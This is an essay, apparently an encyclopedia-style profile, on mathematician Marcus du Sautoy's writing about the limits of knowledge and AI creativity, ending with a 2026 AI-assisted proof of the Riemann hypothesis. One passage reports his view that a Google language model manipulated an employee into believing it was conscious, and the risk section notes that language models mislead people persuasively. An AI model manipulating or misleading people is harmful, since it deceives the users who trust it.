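In *What We Cannot Know* (2016), published in the United States as *The Great Unknown*, du Sautoy took up the question about God that he had avoided in 2008. A radio interviewer in Northern Ireland had pressed him on it. When du Sautoy asked what he or she meant by God, the interviewer replied, "something which transcends human understanding". Du Sautoy first thought this was a cop-out, then decided to take it seriously and look for things that science can never find out. He organises the search around seven "edges" of knowledge.

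The first edge is chaos, and his example is a dice. Newton's laws govern how it falls and bounces, so in principle a perfect measurement of the throw would give the result. But tiny differences in the throw grow with every bounce. If each bounce multiplied an error by ten, measuring a thousand times more accurately would extend the prediction by only three bounces. No measurement is perfect, so some throws will always be unpredictable. The weather behaves the same way, and du Sautoy suspects that much of evolution does too. The extracts in The Marginalian's *Mathematician Marcus du Sautoy on the Unknown, the Horizons of the Knowable* (2017) show that he does not conclude that all futures are unknowable. Equations can be used to land a spacecraft on another planet because small errors matter little in that calculation.

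He is confident that nobody can ever know the ultimate constituents of matter, since there may always be another layer too small to detect. He is less sure about consciousness, or about whether the universe is infinite. By the end he no longer wants to call himself an atheist. He writes that if God is "the existence of things we cannot know", he has in some sense proved that this God exists.

The argument depends entirely on its definition of God. The interviewer had said that God is beyond understanding, and du Sautoy turned this into the claim that whatever is beyond understanding is God. The paradox of unknowability, a result in logic, shows how easy it is to meet this definition. Suppose Julius Caesar died with an even number of hairs on his head and nobody ever finds this out. Then "Caesar had an even number of hairs and nobody ever knows it" is true, but nobody could know it, because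 knowing the first half would make the second half false. Under du Sautoy's definition, this one unknowable truth would be enough to prove that God exists. Dawkins had already objected to this use of words. He told Wood that he was religious in Einstein's sense, full of reverence for deep mysteries, but that using the same label for this and for ordinary belief was almost a misuse of language.

John Durant, who once held a similar professorship at Imperial College London, drew a larger contrast between Dawkins and du Sautoy in Undark's *Book Review* (2016). He thought that Dawkins tends to leave readers feeling that science is all-powerful, while du Sautoy presents it as brilliant but limited. He could not imagine Dawkins writing, as du Sautoy does, that the humanities are the best language we have for understanding what it is to be human. Durant is right about the tone, but he overstates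 the difference. Dawkins said in his 1996 lecture that much remains unknown and that solving one mystery uncovers a deeper one. Du Sautoy goes further by arguing that some questions will never be answered. His book also meets Simonyi's 1995 request that the holder of the professorship be candid about the limits of science.

### Later books

*Thinking Better* (2021) is about mathematics as a source of shortcuts. In one famous example, Gauss is said to have found a quick way to add the numbers from 1 to 100 while at school. Pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on gives fifty pairs that each add up to 101, so the total is 5,050.

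*Around the World in 80 Games* (2023) roughly follows the route of Phileas Fogg, the whist-playing hero of Jules Verne's novel. Whist is game twenty-eight, as Andrew notes in the *Literary Review*. In 2024, du Sautoy told the *New Statesman* that Monopoly players should buy the orange properties because players land on them most often. Many players start a turn from jail, and the orange properties are six, eight and nine squares further on. Two dice give one of those totals in 14 of the 36 possible rolls.

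In *Blueprints* (2025) du Sautoy looks for mathematical structures in the arts. Prime numbers are one of his favourites. In the first movement of Olivier Messiaen's *Quartet for the End of Time*, the piano repeats a rhythm of 17 notes over a sequence of 29 chords. Both numbers are prime, so the two patterns start together again only after 17 × 29 = 493 notes, and the movement ends before then.

### Lectures, television and new audiences

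In 2006, du Sautoy became the third mathematician to give the Christmas Lectures, twenty-eight years after watching Christopher Zeeman's as a schoolboy. The BBC had shown Zeeman's, but Channel Five broadcast du Sautoy's lectures, which he turned into *The Num8er My5teries* (2010), a book on the mathematics of everyday life.

*The Story of Maths* (BBC Four, 2008), a four-part history, took du Sautoy three years from his first conversation with the BBC. For one scene he filmed a zero carved on the wall of a tiny temple at Gwalior in India. He called it the first known zero, although a Cambodian inscription from 683 contains an older one. While promoting his new job on the radio that autumn, he asked the presenter John Humphrys what year a temple burned down if it was built in 50 BC and stood for 75 years. Humphrys said AD 25, but the answer is AD 26, because there was no year zero.

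He followed the series with *The Code* (BBC Two, 2011), three programmes on the mathematics behind nature and everyday life. In *School of Hard Sums*, which began on the comedy channel Dave in 2012, he set puzzles for the comedian Dara Ó Briain and guests.

He has also tried to reach theatre audiences. He advised the company Complicité on *A Disappearing Number* and performed in his own plays *X&Y* and *I is a Strange Loop*. *The Axiom of Choice* (2024), which he wrote and co-directed, is about André Weil, who proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves while in prison in 1940. One scene, in which Weil is about to be shot as a spy in Finland, illustrates chaos theory without equations. The actors play it twice, and whether he lives depends on whether someone drops a butterfly brooch. Du Sautoy was also a judge of the 2026 International Booker Prize, for fiction in English translation,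 which put him among the writers and readers Simonyi had wanted the chair's holder to reach.

Du Sautoy also gives talks in prisons. He told Parrucchiere di Russell that speaking at a science festival is "preaching to the choir" and that he looks for audiences who do not already love mathematics. Some prisoners were fascinated, while others were bored and just happy to be out of their cells for an hour. He thinks short, self-contained stories work best in prisons, because each mathematical idea builds on earlier ones and inmates are often moved before they can finish a course. Prisoners in Siena liked his explanation of why David Beckham wore the number 23 shirt, which is prime.

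## How he came to write about AI, and what he argues

Du Sautoy made two television programmes about thinking machines and algorithms before he wrote a book on AI. In *The Hunt for AI* (BBC, 2012), he examined how close scientists were to building a machine that thinks. He also wrote a BBC article on this question, which begins with him bumping into a neuroscientist while filming *The Code* (extract in Vacilando's *Can computers have true artificial intelligence?*).

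*The Secret Rules of Modern Living: Algorithms* (BBC Four, 2015) was about the step-by-step procedures that computers follow. One of the oldest is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. For 105 and 45, dividing the larger by the smaller leaves a remainder of 15. Dividing 45 by 15 then leaves a remainder of 0, so the answer is 15. Anyone who writes out a procedure like this can explain every step.

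In machine learning, a programmer writes a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the program does well at a task. Nobody chooses the final numbers, and it is hard to say what any one of them does. Du Sautoy joined the Royal Society's working group on machine learning in November 2015, and he told the writer Joanna Penn in a 2019 podcast that he spent a couple of years on it. Four months after he joined, a computer program gave him a personal reason to worry about the subject.

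### AlphaGo and *The Creativity Code*

In the game of Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory. Du Sautoy had long compared mathematics to Go, because strong players rely on intuition and often cannot say why a move is right. Computers had beaten the best humans at chess in the 1990s but were still poor at Go. He told Penn that he had used the game as a "protective shield" against the idea that AI could do mathematics. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Du Sautoy writes that the match set off an "existential crisis", which led to *The Creativity Code* (2019).

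In the book he says it feels almost pointless to want to be the world champion at Go when a machine will always be better. The Spectator's review of the book, *A computer will never write the Brandenburg Concertos* (2019), answers that people still wanted to dethrone the chess champion Magnus Carlsen long after machines had become unbeatable. Du Sautoy later took a similar view. In a November 2023 interview with El País, which Eisatopon reposted as *Mathematician Marcus du Sautoy* (2023), he said AI was no threat to Go because people still enjoy playing.

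He also came to AI through music. He and the composer Emily Howard co-founded PRiSM, a centre for research in science and music at the Royal Northern College of Music in Manchester. The University of Oxford page *Professor Marcus du Sautoy FRS* lists a 2020 paper by Howard, du Sautoy and six colleagues on what makes listeners hear one section of a contemporary piece end and another begin.

In Goethe-Institut's *Artificial Intelligence The Machine that Unleashes Our Creativity*, du Sautoy described an experiment with Bach's music that he took part in at the Barbican in London. An AI learned from all of Bach's keyboard works except the English Suites and then filled gaps in those suites. The audience found it hard to tell where Bach's music stopped and the AI's began, but the harpsichordist said he knew exactly, because the AI's passages were too awkward for the hand. The harpsichordist also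 thought that Bach had tried to capture the rhythms of spoken English, which the AI had never heard. This second reason is doubtful, because Bach did not choose the title "English Suites" and its origin is uncertain. The first reason is enough to support du Sautoy's point that the AI had learned from scores alone.

### Was move 37 creative?

*The Creativity Code* defines creativity as "the drive to come up with something" that is new, surprising and valuable. Du Sautoy told New Humanist in 2019 that he took the definition from Margaret Boden, a philosopher who studied creativity in people and computers. His main example of a machine that meets the three criteria is AlphaGo, for move 37 in its second game against Lee.

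AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, where Go players learn not to play so early in a game. Commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won. The move was new and surprising, and du Sautoy argues that it had value because it won the game. The win is weak evidence on its own, since players also make bad moves in games they win. Champions have since analysed the move and come to admire it, which is better evidence.

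Boden also distinguished three kinds of creativity, which du Sautoy illustrates with examples from mathematics and the arts.

| Kind | What it involves | Du Sautoy's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Working within existing rules | The classification of finite simple groups; Claude Monet |
| Combinational | Joining separate ideas | The proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which used an equation resembling the one for heat flow to settle a question about shapes; Zaha Hadid |
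| Transformational | Changing the rules | The square root of −1; Pablo Picasso |

Du Sautoy counts move 37 as exploratory, which seems right. AlphaGo broke a custom of good play but none of the rules of Go, and there is no sign that it combined ideas from separate fields. However, the classification depends on what counts as a rule. If the rules include what generations of players believed about the fifth line, the move changed one of them. If only the official rules count, no legal move in any game could be transformational, and Go cannot be used to test whether machines are capable of transformational creativity. Du Sautoy had seen no such creativity from a machine by 2019, but he did not rule it out.

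The **Lovelace test**, which dates from 2001, is harder to apply. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. According to Enterprise's *Can AI-produced art be genuinely creative?*, to pass the test a machine must produce its work by a repeatable process, not by chance, and its programmer must be unable to explain how it did so. Du Sautoy adds that the work must express more than the creativity of the programmer or of whoever built the data set.

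Move 37 meets the first condition, because it came from AlphaGo's normal way of choosing moves. Whether it meets the second depends on what counts as an explanation. DeepMind's programmers could describe how AlphaGo learned and searched for moves, and they could look up how highly it had rated this one, but they could not turn that information into the kind of reason a Go teacher would give. If someone later invented a way to do that, the same move would stop passing the test, so the test measures the programmers' ignorance at least as much as the program's creativity.

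AlphaGo first learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaZero used no human games and became stronger, which suggests that machines can find good moves without human examples. Du Sautoy called this "almost true creativity; something from nothing". But he also told Penn that AlphaZero had to work out the rules, when DeepMind had given them to it.

Oddly, the book's example of passing the Lovelace test is a weaker one. The Continuator is a program that improvises in the style of the jazz pianist Bernard Lubat. Michael Harris, another number theorist, discusses it in a review of the book for his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner. Lubat said that the program played ideas that would have taken him years to develop, yet all of it was "unquestionably me". Du Sautoy writes that this seems like the moment a machine passed the test. But the Continuator uses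 Markov chains, picking each note according to how often it followed the previous few in Lubat's own playing. Its programmer can fully explain this process, and Lubat's remark suggests that the music expressed the creativity in the data.

Du Sautoy is more careful about a supposedly AI-written Harry Potter chapter. When he tried the program on his own books, it offered him 18 possible words at each step and left him to choose. He warned Penn that "human writes with the aid of a computer" does not make a good headline.

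### Creativity and consciousness

Although du Sautoy calls move 37 "truly creative", he also says that a machine cannot be more than "a tool for extending human creativity" until it is conscious. His argument, which he has given in the book and in several interviews, goes like this:

1. Nobody can experience another person's mind directly. Two people who both say "pain" cannot check that they feel the same thing.
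2. People create art because they want to share their inner world across this gap, and creativity in the full sense requires that intention.
3. Only a conscious being has an inner world to share.
4. No machine is conscious yet.
5. So no machine is yet creative in the full sense.

He thinks this could change, because he believes consciousness is entirely physical. He argues that a conscious machine would want to tell people what it is like to be a machine, and he told CCCB Lab that only then would its art be worth reading, hearing or looking at.

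The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Du Sautoy supports it with a guess that human creativity and consciousness emerged together, around the time of the first paintings about 40,000 years ago. The Goethe-Institut's interviewer suggested that the first person to kill a mammoth with a stick was creative too. Du Sautoy disagreed, saying that the act lacked surprise and emotional involvement. But the date of the oldest surviving painting cannot show when consciousness began, because inner lives leave no traces.

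The strongest objection to this premise comes from Boden herself. In *The Creative Mind* (1990) she argued that computers can produce ideas that at least appear creative, but she did not think science could settle whether computers really are creative. She considered that partly a philosophical question about meaning and partly a moral decision about how to treat machines. On this view, du Sautoy is choosing to reserve the word "creative" for beings with intentions rather than discovering a limit on machines.

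Du Sautoy's best reply is that his definition of creativity requires a "drive" in whoever produces the work, as well as a product that is new, surprising and valuable. Move 37 can meet the three criteria for the product without AlphaGo having wanted anything, so his two claims are consistent. But he uses "creative" in two senses, and readers have to work out which one he means.

The Spectator's reviewer raised a different problem, that future robots may not be interested in telling stories. Being conscious does not guarantee a wish to communicate. Cats, for example, do not write novels, though many people think they are conscious.

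Du Sautoy also leaves unclear how anyone would know that a machine was conscious. He told the Goethe-Institut that a machine's creativity would be the key to recognising when it had become conscious, and that the change would be a sudden "flip", like water turning to steam. But he told CCCB Lab that if a phone claimed to be conscious, there would be no way to settle whether it was. In 2023 he discussed the Google employee who had become convinced that the company's language model was conscious. The model had described feelings and an inner life, much as du Sautoy expects a conscious machine to do. He said that it was "clearly" not conscious and had manipulated the employee. He may well be right, but if so, a machine's account of its inner life is poor evidence that it has one.

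He told El País that machine consciousness was very far away, but that if it came, people might have to talk about a new species and consider giving it rights, as they do with animals.

### Mathematics as storytelling

Du Sautoy's second argument is about his own profession. Near the start of *The Creativity Code* he wonders whether the job of mathematician will still be open to humans in a few decades. His defence is that proving true statements is only part of mathematics:

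1. A computer can produce true statements without end.
2. Hardly any of them are worth anyone's attention.
3. Mathematicians choose the worthwhile ones by their emotional response, such as surprise at an unexpected connection.
4. A good proof takes its audience on a journey, as a story does.
5. So a machine that only produces true statements is not yet doing mathematics.

For example, a computer could go on forever listing true equations such as 5 = 1² + 2², 13 = 2² + 3² and 17 = 1² + 4². The result worth telling is that every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares, and no prime that leaves remainder 3 is. Du Sautoy's own example is Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel", about a library that holds every possible book. He told CCCB Lab that the library really "houses nothing", because what counts is people's choice of which books are worth reading.

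When he wrote the book, Google and DeepMind were working on machine proofs for Mizar, a library of mathematics that a computer can check. Their system had added 3 per cent to the theorems with machine-made proofs. Du Sautoy called the results "mathematical Muzak" and doubted that any of them would make him gasp. He held the same view of his profession in November 2024, when he told the New Statesman that "a mathematician is a storyteller".

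Harris agrees about the storytelling but thinks du Sautoy worries about the wrong thing. If mathematics is one of the ways people give their lives meaning, he argues, a machine that proves theorems does not take that away, even if it takes away the jobs. Du Sautoy himself quotes the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who expects that if computers could prove every theorem known today, people would find other problems and call those mathematics. Ellenberg's reply is weaker now than in 2019, because it assumes there will always be problems a computer can't solve.

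Research that du Sautoy himself cites provides another objection to the third premise. He told Penn about a team that trained an AI on how people tell stories and then let it choose a path through a branching plot. The AI chose the kind of path that people liked. If a program can learn which plot turns people will enjoy, it might also learn which theorems mathematicians will find surprising, without feeling surprise itself. To reserve storytelling for humans, du Sautoy would need to add his argument about consciousness.

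Du Sautoy prefers to see humans and AI as partners, and DeepMind's 2021 work in mathematics fitted that view well. In one part, researchers trained a network to predict one property of a knot from several others, then looked at which of these the prediction depended on. Mathematicians used this to formulate a conjecture and prove a theorem. Du Sautoy discussed the work with DeepMind's Alex Davies on Numberphile. In 2023 he compared AI to Galileo's telescope because it lets people see patterns in data that they would otherwise miss. He expected mathematicians to use it to "sniff out new things", but expected humans to still be the ones who understand why they are true. In *Blueprints* he returned to another theme of *The Creativity Code*, the hidden structure of art.

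### Risk and regulation

Du Sautoy calls himself a "techno-optimist". He told the Goethe-Institut that the idea of algorithms wiping people out was "just a good Hollywood narrative", and in 2023 he called it "a bit fanciful". He gives little argument for this view. He worries mainly about democracy, because people are easily influenced and language models are good at misleading them. These models learn which words are likely to come next, so what they write can be convincing without being true.

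He told New Humanist that programs were already helping to decide job and mortgage applications for reasons people did not understand, and he mentioned AI weapons as another case where people need to understand a machine's decisions. He expects AI to replace some creative work, such as music for corporate videos. He compares data to labour in the industrial revolution, because people give it away cheaply and others turn it into huge profits.

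Du Sautoy told El País that the companies building AI should not be the only ones to decide how governments regulate it. He wants governments and the public involved, and he wants science students to study the moral side of their work. In these interviews he does not propose any particular rule, such as a licence or a compulsory safety test. He asked who is to blame when a driverless car crashes, but did not answer. On copyright, he suggested that AI might need some kind of legal status, because many people contribute to what it makes. He compared this to films, which a company usually owns.

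His most distinctive idea about safety is that stories could make AI empathetic. He told La Tercera that people need AI to be "on our side", and he hopes that a machine trained on human art will learn to see things from a human point of view. He cites the novelist Ian McEwan, who wondered after the attacks of 11 September 2001 whether the hijackers could have gone ahead if they had imagined themselves into the minds of the passengers. But understanding people is different from caring about them. A confidence trickster understands people well, and du Sautoy assumes that a machine could too when he worries about persuasive language models. A machine also does not need to be conscious to do harm, as his example of AI weapons shows.

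### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, describes the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader version of the statement. A day later, the bodies that run Lean reported that they had checked the proof and found it valid. Mathematicians elsewhere also ran the code for themselves, and several checking programs confirmed that it states the hypothesis correctly and uses no loophole in the software.

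Forshaw (2026) writes in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". No human has read the whole proof, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to pay its million-dollar prize for a solution.

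In *The Creativity Code*, du Sautoy asks why a computer can't join Fermat, Gauss and Wiles by proving theorems. He also asked Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, whether an algorithm could earn election to the Royal Society with a proof. Hassabis replied, "We're already on the case." Harris thought this promise had turned out to be hollow. It no longer looks hollow, and computers can now prove important theorems.

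The proof is also the best objection to the storytelling argument. As Yates points out, mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". The new proof made all of them theorems before anyone could explain it as a story. A true statement can therefore be very valuable without a narrative, which the comparison with Muzak does not account for.

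Du Sautoy could answer that humans chose the problem. Riemann stated the hypothesis, and generations of mathematicians decided that it mattered. Machines had done less to set the direction of mathematics. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge before the Riemann proof, said his company's model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". Building new branches would be the transformational creativity that du Sautoy had not yet seen in 2019.

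The proof also supports his fourth premise, because mathematicians clearly want more than the checked code. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can understand and share. Their argument fails as a reason to doubt the theorem, since anyone with enough computing power can run the check, but it is more convincing as an account of what mathematicians still lack. Terence Tao had argued that summer that mathematics should put less emphasis on finding proofs first and more on digesting them, so that a result ends up with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for his talk on 1 December.

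Yates calls the proof mathematics' "Move 37 moment". The comparison captures the shock, but 17 million lines of code are much harder to learn from than the single move Go champions could study. Someone or something still has to find the story in the code, and du Sautoy's argument about storytelling doesn't show that it must be a person.

Du Sautoy does not appear to have commented publicly on the proof by early December.
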